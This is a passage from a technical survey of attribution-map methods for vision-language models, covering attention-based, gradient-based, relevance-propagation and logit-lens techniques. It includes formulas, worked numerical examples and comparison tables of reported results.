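Because sinks stay in place from word to word, they can also be removed without knowing anything about their states. Cao, Gui and Wang (2024), in *Emerging Pixel Grounding in Large Multi-modal Models Without Grounding Supervision*, do this in a method called attend-and-segment. They compute the plain average map for each of the $r$ tokens in the answer and subtract the mean of all these maps:

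$$A_t^{\text{norm}} = A_t - \frac{1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r} A_k.$$

Suppose that, in the five-token answer "A dog on the sofa", a sink has a weight of 0.030 for every token. A patch on the dog has a weight of 0.012 for "dog" and 0.002 for each of the other four tokens, so its average is 0.004. In the raw map for "dog", the sink is 2.5 times as bright as the dog patch. After each patch's average is subtracted, the sink is at zero and the dog patch is at 0.008.

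Subtracting the mean map removes anything constant across tokens, including real evidence that the model uses throughout the answer. If every word of a caption depends on the same dog, the dog fades from every map. The method still suits captions, but it works poorly for very short answers. With a one-token answer such as "Yes", the mean map equals the token's own map, so the result is blank. With two tokens, the result is $(A_1 - A_2)/2$ for the first and the negative of that for the second.

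To get an outline, Cao and colleagues pass the brightest point of the map to the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a separate network that outlines the object at a given point. They tested this on captions in which annotators had linked phrases to outlined objects. The main score, mask recall, counts a phrase as found when its wording and outline both match the annotations closely enough.

| Model | Trained on outlines? | Mask recall | Mean overlap of outlines |
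|---|---|---|---|
| GLaMM | Yes | 41.8 | 66.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with attend-and-segment | No | 44.2 | 58.0 |
| DiffLMM with attend-and-segment | No | 46.6 | 61.2 |

DiffLMM is Cao and colleagues' variant of LLaVA-1.5, with an image-generation model added to the encoder. Its recall was 44.1 without the subtraction, which adds 2.5 points. GLaMM's outlines are more accurate on average. The other two may have higher recall partly because their captions matched the human reference captions better.

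These scores overstate the attention map's quality because SAM supplies the shape. Giving SAM the whole map instead of its brightest point lowered recall to 36.5. In a separate test on COCO photographs, the brightest point for LLaVA-1.5 fell on an object of the right category in 34% of cases, compared with 11% for random points. The map clearly contains information about location, but its brightest point usually misses the object.

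### Three heads that find the object

Attend-and-segment still averages attention over all heads. Kang and colleagues kept only a few heads in the study that described the noisy average. They gave the model a photograph and a phrase describing one object in it, and recorded each head's attention from the last token of the phrase to the image.

The researchers first computed each head's attention sum, the total of its attention weights on the visual tokens. They averaged these sums over 1,000 examples from RefCOCO, a collection of photographs with phrases describing objects in them, and most heads had low averages. They then sorted the averages and kept the heads above the sharpest bend in the curve, at 0.24 for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

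A head can attend strongly to the image without focusing on any one place, so their second criterion was spatial entropy. They mark every grid cell above the map's mean and group touching cells into connected patches $C_1, \dots, C_N$. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(C_i) \log P(C_i), \qquad P(C_i) = \frac{|C_i|}{\sum_k |C_k|},$$

where $|C_i|$ is the number of cells in a patch. A single patch has an entropy of 0. Two patches of 10 cells each have 0.69 (in natural logarithms), and patches of 18 and 2 cells have 0.33.

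Low entropy means that the attention is compact, but not necessarily on the right object. To find heads that reliably follow the phrase, Kang and colleagues counted in how many of the 1,000 examples each head was among the ten with the lowest entropy. The heads with the highest counts are their localization heads. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, head 24 of layer 14 had the highest count. The procedure uses no object outlines, but in every model they examined, the ranking correlated above 0.7 with how well each head's map overlapped the true object.

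Three attention heads were enough to locate the described object. The method smooths and adds their maps, then draws a box around the bright area. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least one half. On RefCOCO's validation set, 86.5% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's boxes were correct, compared with 87.0% for Shikra-7B, which was trained to produce boxes, and 65.0% for the best earlier method without such training. On ReasonSeg, where finding the object takes reasoning or background knowledge, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 48.7 and LISA-7B, which was trained to outline objects, scored 48.8.

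Results depend heavily on how the heads are selected. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, choosing heads by attention sum alone gave 23.9% correct boxes, and choosing by entropy alone gave 31.3%. Using both criteria gave 67.4% with new heads picked for every photograph and 87.2% with a fixed set. The average outlining score over ten models also varied with the number of heads, rising from 64.5 with one to 67.1 with three, then falling to 58.9 with five.

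These maps show where a model locates a phrase it has just read. An attribution map has to show what a word in the answer depended on, and a map that locates phrases well may not do that. Localization heads can still help diagnose errors. When LLaVA-1.5-13B was asked for the third banana from the right, it chose the wrong one, and a localization head's map covered both the third and the fourth. This is consistent with the model having trouble counting, but the map alone can't establish the cause.

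### Do the selected heads matter to the answer?

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested how much the choice of heads depends on the selection method, and whether the model needs the selected heads. The scores they studied rank heads by their attention to the image region the question is about. A head's score is the total weight it gives to the region's visual tokens, averaged over many examples and over a chosen set of text positions, which Kadir and Sonntag call the attention source.

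The experiments used Qwen3-VL-8B and varied three factors. The attention source was the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the question, or the tokens of the generated answer. The question either gave a position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or named an object ("Find the truck."). The images were strips of either comic panels or COCO photographs. For each of the 12 combinations, the 100 highest-scoring heads were kept, about 9% of the model's total.

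| What changed between two settings | Heads in common, out of 100 (median) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (two halves of the same data) | – | 96–99 |
| Images | 84 | 78–91 |
| Type of question | 55 | 35–79 |
| Attention source | 49 | 36–79 |

Reading the attention from a different position thus replaced about half of the heads. The two sets still share more than the about 9 heads expected by chance, but far too few to treat a model's visual heads as a single fixed set.

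To test whether the model needs a set of heads, Kadir and Sonntag blocked those heads' attention to the image, a technique called attention knockout. In the first test, the model chose which of four objects a photograph showed. The score is the fall in the right answer's probability after knockout, minus the fall when the photograph showed none of the four. In the second test, the image was a grid of pictures. The score is the right answer's probability when the heads cannot attend to an irrelevant picture, minus its probability when they cannot attend to the relevant one.

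| Question type and attention source | Four objects, comics / COCO heads | Picture grid, comics / COCO heads |
|---|---|---|
| Position, last token | −0.009 / −0.002 | 0.004 / 0.001 |
| Position, answer tokens | 0.017 / 0.038 | 0.226 / 0.268 |
| Position, question tokens | 0.043 / 0.036 | 0.194 / 0.222 |
| Object, last token | 0.002 / −0.002 | 0.005 / 0.007 |
| Object, answer tokens | 0.030 / 0.010 | 0.247 / 0.181 |
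| Object, question tokens | 0.116 / 0.126 | 0.381 / 0.333 |

In the first test, only the two sets in the bottom row stood out individually after correcting for the 12 sets tested. Their effects were larger than those of all 250 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Taking the 100 heads with the most attention to the image gave an effect of −0.002. In the second test, heads found from answer tokens also mattered, while those found from the last token again made almost no difference. The result for the bottom row held on Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, with smaller effects of 0.054 and 0.029.

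In a further experiment on the COCO set in the bottom row, blocking attention to the image only at the question and answer options lowered the probability by 0.140. Blocking it only at the last position, whose row the basic recipe uses, had no effect. In these heads, the information that mattered reached the answer through the question, the kind of path that a plain attention map misses. The route may differ between models and tasks. When a model has to name the main object in a photograph, *Interpreting Attention Heads* finds that image information goes to the last position and to the nearby tokens that mark the assistant's turn.

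A score near zero does not prove that the heads are unused, because the other 91% can still supply the same information. Kadir and Sonntag also did not test the three localization heads, which must meet the added requirement of compact attention. But those heads are still selected using attention at the last token, so their accuracy in finding objects is no evidence that the model relies on them.

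Researchers have also tried to validate heads by steering. They force a set of heads to attend to one part of the image and check whether the answer changes to match. Kadir and Sonntag steered each set toward the picture with the right answer, then toward a wrong one, and compared the probabilities of the right answer. No discovered set did reliably better than random heads from the same layers. The COCO set in the bottom row, which was the most necessary set in the four-object test, scored 0.148, while its matching random sets averaged 0.147.

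Individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84. A study that compares its heads with a single random set, as Gandikota and Bau did in their 2026 work on steering "gaze heads", could therefore find a large advantage or none by chance. These results apply to the very strong steering that earlier work used by default. A pilot suggested that several of the discovered sets perform differently from random ones when steering is weaker.

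### Attention weight and contribution

*Interpreting Attention Heads* measures what each head contributes with a method called head attribution. It repeatedly disables random groups of heads, replacing the image information they receive with an average, and records the logit of the right answer. A linear regression then estimates how much each head adds:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) = x^{\top}\theta + b,$$

where $x$ has a 1 for each working head and a 0 for each disabled one, $\theta$ holds the heads' contributions, and $b$ is a constant. Disabling groups matters because other heads can compensate for the loss of a single one. Across ten models naming the main object in a photograph, predicted and actual logits correlated above 0.88, so the estimates describe the models' behaviour on this task fairly well.

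Some heads that attended strongly to the image contributed little to the logit, and restoring the same share of the logit took more heads when they were ranked by attention than when they were ranked by contribution. Heads that attend more to the image have more influence on an average map, so heads that hardly affect the answer can dominate it.

The relationship is somewhat better for individual visual tokens. Their attention weights correlated to some extent with their importance, although many tokens with high weights were unnecessary. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* that masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered three models' accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 points, even though the sharpness of the attention hardly predicted whether an answer was correct. Strong attention also doesn't mean that an object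 exists, since *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) reports nearly identical amounts of attention for real and invented objects.

Attention may also be more faithful for some images than for others. *AnswerMap* cites Song, Wang and colleagues' *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous* (2026) for this finding, and for the observation that often no attended region is necessary by itself. The photograph with two dogs would produce that pattern. A test that removes one region at a time would count against an attention map that highlights both dogs, even though both may have supplied evidence for the answer.

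## Gradient-weighted attention and relevance propagation

An attention weight shows how strongly the model attended to a region of the image, but not whether this made the chosen word more likely. A gradient adds this information by measuring the rate at which the word's logit changes when the attention weight changes slightly. One backward pass, which runs through the layers in reverse, can compute the gradient for every attention weight.

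Suppose a head's output is $o = \sum_j A_j v_j$, where $A_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$ and $v_j$ is the token's value vector. The gradient of the word's logit $z$ with respect to that weight is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial A_j} = \frac{\partial z}{\partial o} \cdot v_j.$$

The gradient is positive if the value vector points in a direction that raises the logit and negative if it points the other way. For an attention sink with a tiny value vector, the gradient is close to zero however much attention the sink receives. The gradient also depends on the word being explained. If a head attends equally to a dog and a sofa, the gradient for "dog" can be higher on the dog's patches and the gradient for "sofa" higher on the sofa's.

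### The Chefer update

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, combine attention and gradients in a rule that several later methods modify. In each layer, they multiply every attention weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero and average over the heads. They then add the result to a running relevance matrix $R$:

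$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \left(\nabla A^h \odot A^h\right)^+, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R.$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and $+$ keeps the positive part. $R$ starts as the identity matrix because each position holds only its own content before the first layer. After the last layer, the row of $R$ for the predicting position gives a score for every visual token. Chefer and colleagues give further rules for models with separate attention layers between image and text, but LLaVA needs only this one because its image and text form a single sequence.

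The example model again has a visual token, a question word and a last position that predicts the next word. After the first layer, the question word has a running relevance of 0.3 for the visual token, and the last position has none. The second and final layer has two heads. The table shows the last position's attention weights multiplied by their gradients, using invented numbers.

| | Visual token | Question word | Last position |
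|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2 |
| Head 2 | 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.3 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.2 × 0 = 0 |
| Average of positive parts | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |

The last position's new score for the visual token is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.22, and slightly over half of it comes through the question word. The rows for the other two positions don't change because, in the final layer, only the last position's attention can affect the next word, so the other gradients are zero.

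Head 2 gives the visual token most of its attention, but the gradient there is negative, so more attention to the token would make the word less likely. The update sets the resulting −0.3 to zero, so the two heads average 0.1 on the visual token instead of −0.05. A Chefer map can therefore be bright over a region that, on balance, makes the word less likely.

Stan and colleagues adapted the update to LLaVA-1.5-7B in LVLM-Interpret, an interactive tool for inspecting a model's answers. In their case study, they ran it through the language model's attention layers and stopped at the visual tokens. They arranged these tokens' scores in the image grid and enlarged it to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values.

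The same row of $R$ also scores the text, so a user can compare the relevance of the image and the text. When LLaVA-1.5 gave contradictory answers about the garbage truck's door, the words "open" and "closed" had more relevance to the text than to the image. In its answer about the man's shirt, "yellow" had more relevance to the image, and recolouring the shirt changed the answer. The scores matched the model's behaviour in both examples. A rescaled heat map alone would not have shown the difference.

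### Weighting the layers

The Chefer update can fail badly in a deep model. Shen applied it to Qwen2.5-VL-32B and compared the resulting maps with the human attention maps from VQA-HAT that were used to test GLIMPSE. The two sets of maps were negatively correlated when the update ran through every layer, but positively correlated when it used only the last 12. This is probably because the update only adds positive amounts, so errors from early layers cannot cancel out and every later layer passes them on.

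GLIMPSE, Shen's method, keeps all the layers but gives them unequal weights. It also replaces the plain average over heads. Each head $h$ gets a weight that grows with

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} \left(g^h_{ij} A^h_{ij}\right)^+}{\sum_{i,j} \left(g^h_{ij}\right)^+},$$

where $g^h_{ij}$ is the gradient for the attention weight $A^h_{ij}$. This ratio is the head's average attention weight over the places where more attention would raise the logit, counting places with larger gradients more. A head therefore scores well if it already attends to the places that the gradient favours.

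The weight of layer $\ell$ is

$$\alpha_\ell = \frac{g_\ell\, s_\ell}{\sum_k g_k\, s_k}, \qquad s_\ell \propto e^{\lambda_d \ell},$$

where $g_\ell$ measures the overall size of the layer's gradients and $s_\ell$ is a fixed preference for deep layers. GLIMPSE multiplies each layer's combined map by $\alpha_\ell$ before adding it to the running relevance.

The table compares the resulting maps for whole answers. NSS is the map's average value at the 5% of places people looked at most, measured in standard deviations above the map's mean. The two areas cover removal or restoration of the top 30% of patches.

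| Method | Rank correlation | NSS | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.015 | 0.485 | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Rollout | −0.010 | −0.082 | 0.901 | 0.133 |
| Chefer, all layers | −0.153 | −0.205 | 0.896 | 0.194 |
| Chefer, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.591 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.250 | 1.014 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Human maps | – | – | 0.589 | 0.502 |

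GLIMPSE is the best of the computed methods, but the human maps do better on both curves. On average, the places where people looked showed what the model's answer depended on more accurately than any map computed from the model.

GLIMPSE's advantage depends mostly on its preference for deep layers. Without it, the rank correlation drops from 0.250 to −0.167, about as low as that of the Chefer update over all layers. Leaving out the gradient size lowers the correlation only to 0.213, and averaging the heads equally lowers it to 0.234. In Shen's best setting ($\lambda_d = 0.2$), the weight given to each layer is 1.22 times that of the layer before, so the last 20 layers receive about 98% of the total weight. Shen fixed this preference in advance instead of deriving it from the model's behaviour, so it may not suit another model.

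### Separate gradients for every layer

*DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) computes relevance separately at each layer instead of passing it from layer to layer. After each layer, it applies the logit lens to the state at the last position to get the logit of the chosen word, then computes that logit's gradient with respect to the same layer's attention weights. The gradients for the visual tokens form one map per head, and DEX-AR adds these maps across heads and layers without multiplying them by the attention weights.

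To reduce noise, DEX-AR weights each head by

$$w = \left(\max_{j \in \text{image}} G_j - \max_{j \in \text{text}} G_j\right)^+,$$

where $G_j$ is the gradient for token $j$. Heads whose largest gradient falls on the text drop out. Bousselham and colleagues use the maximum because an average would favour large objects such as the sky over small ones such as a tennis ball. To make a map for a whole answer, they weight each word in a similar way, taking both maxima over all heads and layers. They tested the filters on questions and answers with annotations that separate words drawn from the image from filler words. The two filters together raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 9.16 to 96.12.

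The filters can also remove real evidence. If a word's largest gradient is 0.8 for the image and 0.9 for the text, its weight is zero, although the image may have been essential to it. If the map uses gradients without attention weights, it can highlight a patch that received little attention from the head, because the gradient measures the effect of increasing attention to the patch.

### Ranking heads by estimated knockout

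Attention knockout is a more direct test of a head's importance. Measuring the fall in the word's logit exactly would take a separate computation for each of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 heads, for every word. Wahba and colleagues estimate it from gradients in WISH. For a head that is blocked from a set $B$ of visual tokens, the estimated fall in the logit is

$$\Delta(B) \approx \frac{\sum_{j \in B} A_j\,(G_j - \bar{G})}{1 - \sum_{j \in B} A_j}, \qquad \bar{G} = \sum_k A_k G_k,$$

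where $\bar{G}$ averages the gradients over everything the head attends to, text included. As in DEX-AR, the logit comes from the head's own layer. Subtracting $\bar{G}$ and dividing by the remaining weight account for softmax, which redistributes the blocked attention among the other tokens.

For example, a head might have weight 0.2 on a dog patch with gradient 3, weight 0.3 on a sky patch with gradient 0, and weight 0.5 on text with gradient 0.4. The attention-weighted average gradient is 0.6 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.8. Blocking the dog patch lowers the logit by an estimated 0.2 × (3 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.55. Multiplying weight by gradient gives 0.6, which leaves out the 0.05 that the logit regains when some of the freed attention moves to the text.

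The score for the sky patch is negative because blocking it would move attention to more useful places. WISH ranks heads by the estimated effect of blocking only their tokens with positive scores. The sorted head scores fall steeply and then level off, and WISH keeps the heads before this knee. For the word "sheep" in one LLaVA-1.5 caption, it kept 71 heads.

WISH then makes a map from each kept head's positive gradients and replaces every cell with the median of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood. It combines the maps by taking a weighted median at each cell, with more weight on higher-ranked heads. This limits the influence of a single extreme head. For example, if three equally weighted heads have values of 0.1, 0.2 and 9 at a cell, the median is 0.2 but the mean is 3.1.

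The median rank correlation between the estimate and exact knockout was at least 0.999 in each of six models. Such close agreement is plausible because the logit comes from the head's own layer, so the calculation has few steps that could introduce error. The agreement doesn't show that the head matters to the final word, which also depends on all the later layers.

Wahba and colleagues tested the effect on the final word by simultaneously blocking all the selected heads from attending to the image. Across the six models, this reduced the probability of object words by a factor of 1.2 to 2.4 for PASCAL VOC captions and 1.7 to 5.8 for COCO captions. Blocking the same number of random heads had almost no effect. The test somewhat favours WISH because it measures nearly what WISH selects heads for. Still, it distinguishes influencing the word from attending to the right region. Heads selected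 with the help of the object's true outline had at most 37% of WISH's effect on average, while heads selected with DEX-AR's weights had about two thirds of it.

The next table gives deletion scores for the maps themselves, where higher is better. The first number in each pair is for object words in captions of PASCAL VOC photographs, and the second is for answers to VQAv2 questions.

| Model | Raw attention | Chefer | DEX-AR | WISH |
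|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.91 / 0.44 | 1.76 / 0.46 | 2.48 / 0.42 | 2.71 / 0.49 |
| BakLLaVA | 2.63 / 0.42 | 2.56 / 0.45 | 3.05 / 0.37 | 3.36 / 0.49 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.19 / 0.80 | 1.11 / 0.65 | 1.54 / 0.79 | 1.99 / 0.92 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 1.08 / 1.09 | 1.17 / 1.26 | 1.08 / 1.24 | 1.32 / 1.11 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 1.51 / 0.29 | 1.37 / 0.23 | 1.69 / 0.19 | 1.98 / 0.39 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 1.32 / 0.71 | 1.16 / 0.66 | 1.50 / 0.53 | 1.91 / 0.70 |

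WISH scores highest for object words in every model. For answers, its lead over raw attention is smaller and disappears on LLaVA-OneVision-2. DEX-AR beats raw attention for object words in five models but does worse for answers in five. By contrast, Bousselham and colleagues report a consistent improvement on VQAv2. The two papers share two authors, so the difference is unlikely to reflect bias against DEX-AR. The Chefer update beats raw attention for object words in only one model, so gradients alone evidently don't guarantee a better map.

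The object words come from the model, but the VQAv2 answers come from human annotators, so some of the VQAv2 maps explain an answer the model might not have given.

The choice of heads accounts for much of WISH's advantage. On PASCAL VOC, its average deletion score over the six models is 2.21, compared with 1.76 when it uses every head with a positive score and 1.05 when it uses random heads. The 3 by 3 filter contributes more to appearance than to the deletion score. Without it, the overlap with object outlines falls from 36.6% to 28.7%, but the deletion score falls only from 2.21 to 2.03. Replacing the weighted median with a plain mean barely changes the deletion score (2.20).

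### Sharing out the logit

The methods above build their maps from attention layers alone. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the word's logit and divides it among the inputs of every operation in turn, including the feed-forward networks between attention layers. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) introduced rules for the operations inside attention.

LRP aims to satisfy a conservation law, which requires the total relevance $R$ to stay the same from one layer to the next:

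$$\sum_i R_i^{(l-1)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l)}.$$

In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), if the logit of "dog" is 8, the relevance of the inputs should also sum to 8, so a patch with relevance 2 accounts for a quarter of the logit. Relevance can be negative, so unlike a Chefer map, an LRP map can show evidence against a word.

When an operation adds up several terms, each input receives relevance in proportion to its term. Attention also multiplies weights by values, $O = AV$, and there AttnLRP gives half of each term's relevance to the weight and half to the value:

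$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p A_{ji} V_{ip}\, \frac{R(O_{jp})}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose one entry of a head's output is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1.0 and has relevance 1. The first token supplied 0.8 of it, so its weight and its value get 0.4 each. The second token's weight and value get 0.1 each, and the total is still 1.

The value's share goes back to the token's own state. The weight's share goes through softmax to the attention scores, and from there to the queries and keys that produced them. For a score $x_i$ that softmax turned into the weight $s_i$, the rule is

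$$R(x_i) = x_i \left( R(s_i) - s_i \sum_j R(s_j) \right).$$

This rule passes only part of the relevance on to the scores. Achtibat and colleagues assign the rest to a constant term, because softmax spreads attention evenly when every score is zero, and that even spread doesn't come from any input.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues found in *XAI for Transformers* that gradients in transformers describe the function only locally, mainly because of attention heads and normalization layers. Their method, CP-LRP, treats attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. *HiLRP* (2026) compares this values-only rule with AttnLRP's softmax rule on image classifiers. The values-only rule kept 0.82 of the relevance, while AttnLRP's rule kept only 0.29. On the standard classifier ViT-B, however, AttnLRP's rule located objects better.

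The choice of rule affects which of an assistant's inputs can receive credit. If the word "dog" in the question directs a head's attention to the dog's patches, the values-only rule credits the patches for what they supplied but gives the word no credit for selecting them. AttnLRP can credit both, although its scores no longer add up to the logit.

An older method, gradient times input, multiplies each input by the logit's gradient with respect to that input. It agrees with LRP on a layer that only adds up weighted inputs, but not on two other operations common in transformers. For a product such as $AV$, it assigns the full product to each factor, so the total is twice the output. For a normalization layer, it gives a total near zero, because making all the inputs 1% larger leaves the normalized output almost unchanged. AttnLRP halves the relevance assigned to each factor in a product and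 passes relevance through normalization unchanged.

These differences matter in practice. Achtibat and colleagues removed input tokens once from least to most relevant and once from most to least relevant, then measured the area between the two curves. A larger area is better. The table shows the results for predicting the next word of Wikipedia text with LLaMA 2-7B and for classifying ImageNet photographs with ViT-B-16.

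| Method | LLaMA 2-7B | ViT-B-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Chefer update | 9.79 | 2.60 |
| CP-LRP, original | 7.85 | 2.53 |
| CP-LRP with noise reduction | – | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP (with noise reduction for ViT-B-16) | 10.93 | 6.19 |

On the classifier, almost all of AttnLRP's lead over the original CP-LRP comes from a separate rule that reduces noise in linear layers. Achtibat and colleagues saw no noise in language models and did not use the rule there. They did not test a vision-language assistant, which contains both kinds of network. An AttnLRP map that continues through the image encoder to the pixels would probably need the rule in the encoder.

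One weakness of sharing relevance equally among the factors of a product is that two programs that compute the same function can produce different maps. If a program multiplies three factors in one step, each gets a third of the relevance. If it multiplies two of them first and then the third, the shares are a quarter, a quarter and a half. *Revisiting LRP* raises another objection: existing LRP methods for transformers give no relevance to positional encodings, which violates conservation. Researchers nevertheless use relevance propagation for more than making maps. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), for example, uses it to reduce invented content while a model writes.

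### LLaVA-CAM

LLaVA-CAM is an adaptation of Grad-CAM, a well-known method for image classifiers, to LLaVA. Grad-CAM works on the states of a single layer. If $F_{jk}$ is dimension $k$ of the state at grid position $j$, it averages the gradient for each dimension over all $N$ positions and uses the averages as weights:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\partial z}{\partial F_{jk}}, \qquad M_j = \left(\sum_k w_k F_{jk}\right)^+.$$

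A patch is bright in the map $M$ if its state is strong in the dimensions that generally raise the word's logit. With a language assistant, this calculation cannot use the visual tokens' states after the last layer, because at that point the next word depends only on the last position and the gradient for every visual token is zero. The user has to choose an earlier layer, and the map may change with that choice.

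*From Redundancy to Relevance* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced LLaVA-CAM, studied how information flows between image and text during complex reasoning. The flow appeared to converge in shallow layers, where the image tokens were also found to be redundant. Merging image tokens in those layers consistently improved results across several models. Convergence in shallow layers can be compatible with GLIMPSE's need to suppress early layers, despite the apparent conflict, because a layer may move a lot of image information without producing a readable map for one word.

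LLaVA-CAM's results are often unspecific when used as attribution maps. In the supplement to *Where MLLMs Attend* (2026), Chen and colleagues show examples on LLaVA-1.5 in which the maps spread across the whole scene, though they chose these examples to illustrate their own competing method.

### Learning to predict the map

Chefer maps are slow to compute, so Stan, Aflalo and colleagues (2024), who also built LVLM-Interpret, trained a small network to approximate them in *FastRM*. They computed Chefer maps for LLaVA-1.5's answers to 10,000 questions, which gave 100,000 training examples, one per answer token. They labelled an image patch relevant if its score was at least 30% of the highest score in its map. The network takes the language model's final states and predicts the probability that each of the 576 patches is relevant. It needs no gradients or stored attention weights.

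On one NVIDIA A100 processor, the original method took about 15 seconds for 10 output tokens and 14 minutes for 100. FastRM took 0.35 seconds for 100 tokens. On average across the test questions, it was 620 times as fast and used 44% less memory.

To test the maps, Stan and colleagues masked the highest-ranked patches and measured how far LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell on questions with short answers. It fell faster with FastRM than with Grad-CAM or random masking, but more slowly than with the original Chefer maps. FastRM's accuracy at labelling patches is less informative. Over 90% of image tokens score below 5% of the maximum, so a network that labelled every patch irrelevant would be right more than 90% of the time.

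FastRM also inherits the weaknesses of its training maps, so even a perfect imitation of the Chefer update will highlight the wrong region whenever the update does. Because FastRM learned from typical answers, it might also predict a typical map when the model it explains fails in an unusual way, which is often when a user most wants an explanation.

### Memory, time and access

Storing attention weights takes up much of the memory. With 700 tokens, the 1,024 heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B produce about 500 million weights, which take up 1 gigabyte at two bytes each, and their gradients take up another. The number of weights grows with the square of the sequence length, so memory quickly becomes a problem for long answers and high-resolution images. At 3,000 tokens, the weights alone would need about 18 gigabytes.

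Computation time grows with the length of the answer, because each explained token needs its own gradients. GLIMPSE uses one backward pass per generated token. AttnLRP needs two forward passes and one backward pass per target if the software recomputes intermediate results to save memory. Removing each of LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens in turn takes far more computation, at 576 forward passes, but hardly any extra memory.

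LRP also takes more programming, since every type of operation needs a rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) reduces this work by attaching the rules to the basic operations that automatic-differentiation software already records.

Users who can reach a commercial assistant only through its text interface cannot compute gradients or run FastRM, even if the service also returns word probabilities. They can run these methods on a similar open model, but the result explains that model's answer, which may depend on different parts of the image.

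### Where gradients fail

A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing a whole region. With two dogs on the sofa, the model may already give "dog" such a high probability that slightly weakening the evidence from either one barely changes it. In this situation, called saturation, both gradients are close to zero, and the map is dark over the two dogs that together account for the word.

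Saturation also occurs inside attention. If a head puts 99% of its attention on one patch, a small change in the patch's score barely changes the weight, so AttnLRP's softmax rule passes almost no relevance to the score. Methods that take gradients with respect to the weights, such as the Chefer update, avoid this problem. WISH corrects for it by dividing by the remaining weight, which is 0.01 here. That correction applies only within a single head and does not help if another head or the second dog could supply the same evidence.

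Integrated Gradients addresses saturation by averaging the gradient over a series of inputs between an empty baseline and the real input, which includes points before saturation sets in. In Achtibat and colleagues' test on LLaMA 2-7B, it scored 4.05, higher than gradient times input (0.18) but lower than AttnLRP (10.93). SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, scored −2.22, worse than a random ranking.

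## Reading image tokens through the output vocabulary

The logit-lens method applies the output head to the state of every visual token, takes the logit of the word being explained, and arranges these logits in the image grid to form a map. It doesn't need gradients or attention weights. One run of the model supplies all the states, so mapping every word of an answer takes little extra computation.

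### One logit per patch

For visual token $i$ with state $h_i$, the score is

$$a_i = w \cdot h_i,$$

where $w$ holds the output head's weights for the word. Li and colleagues use the states after the last layer and set negative scores to zero. The table shows an invented photograph with four patches. The states have two dimensions instead of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 4,096, and the weights for "dog" are (2, 1).

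| Patch | State | Logit of "dog" | Cosine of the angle to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | (3, 1) | 7 | 0.99 |
| Dog's body | (2, 2) | 6 | 0.95 |
| Sofa | (−2, 1) | −3 | −0.60 |
| Wall | (−2, 12) | 8 | 0.29 |

The sofa is dark and both dog patches are bright, as they should be, but the wall is brightest. The wall's state is only weakly aligned with "dog", but its norm is so large that the logit is still high. *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attention sinks often distort logit-lens maps in this way, and uses the angle instead of the logit. Normalizing each state before applying the output head, as the model does at the last position, should also help.

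Another option is to convert each patch's logits into probabilities over the vocabulary, as *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does. A patch is then bright only if "dog" is more probable there than other words.

For most of an object's patches, the top word is not the object's name. Neo and colleagues used photographs with a fairly large object and measured the share of the object's patches whose top word was its name. Even in the best layer for each photograph, this share averaged 23.7% for LLaVA-1.5 and 6.5% for Qwen2-VL-2B. A map doesn't need the name to rank first, since it only compares one word's logits across patches.

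A dark patch may still hold the information in a form that the output head can't read. In late layers, *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) found patches that decoded to commas and words like "a" and "in". Removing a component that the patch states share with text made words such as "bench" and "refrigerator" appear. In an input-layer example from *LatentLens* (2026), the logit lens produces "hausen" and "experiment" for a patch that the paper's method matches to phrases about lettering on a train.

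### Token Activation Map

Maps for words such as "plate" and "fork" overlap, and Li and colleagues built Token Activation Map (TAM) to remove this overlap. They attribute it to interference from earlier words, but the causal mask keeps those words from changing the visual tokens, so the raw map for "fork" is the same whether or not the caption has already mentioned a plate. The overlap more likely occurs because related words have similar output weights, so a patch that raises the score for "plate" also raises the score for "fork" to some extent. TAM can still use the earlier words' maps to estimate what to remove.

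TAM computes a raw map $A_k$ for every earlier token $k$ in the question and answer, and takes a weighted average:

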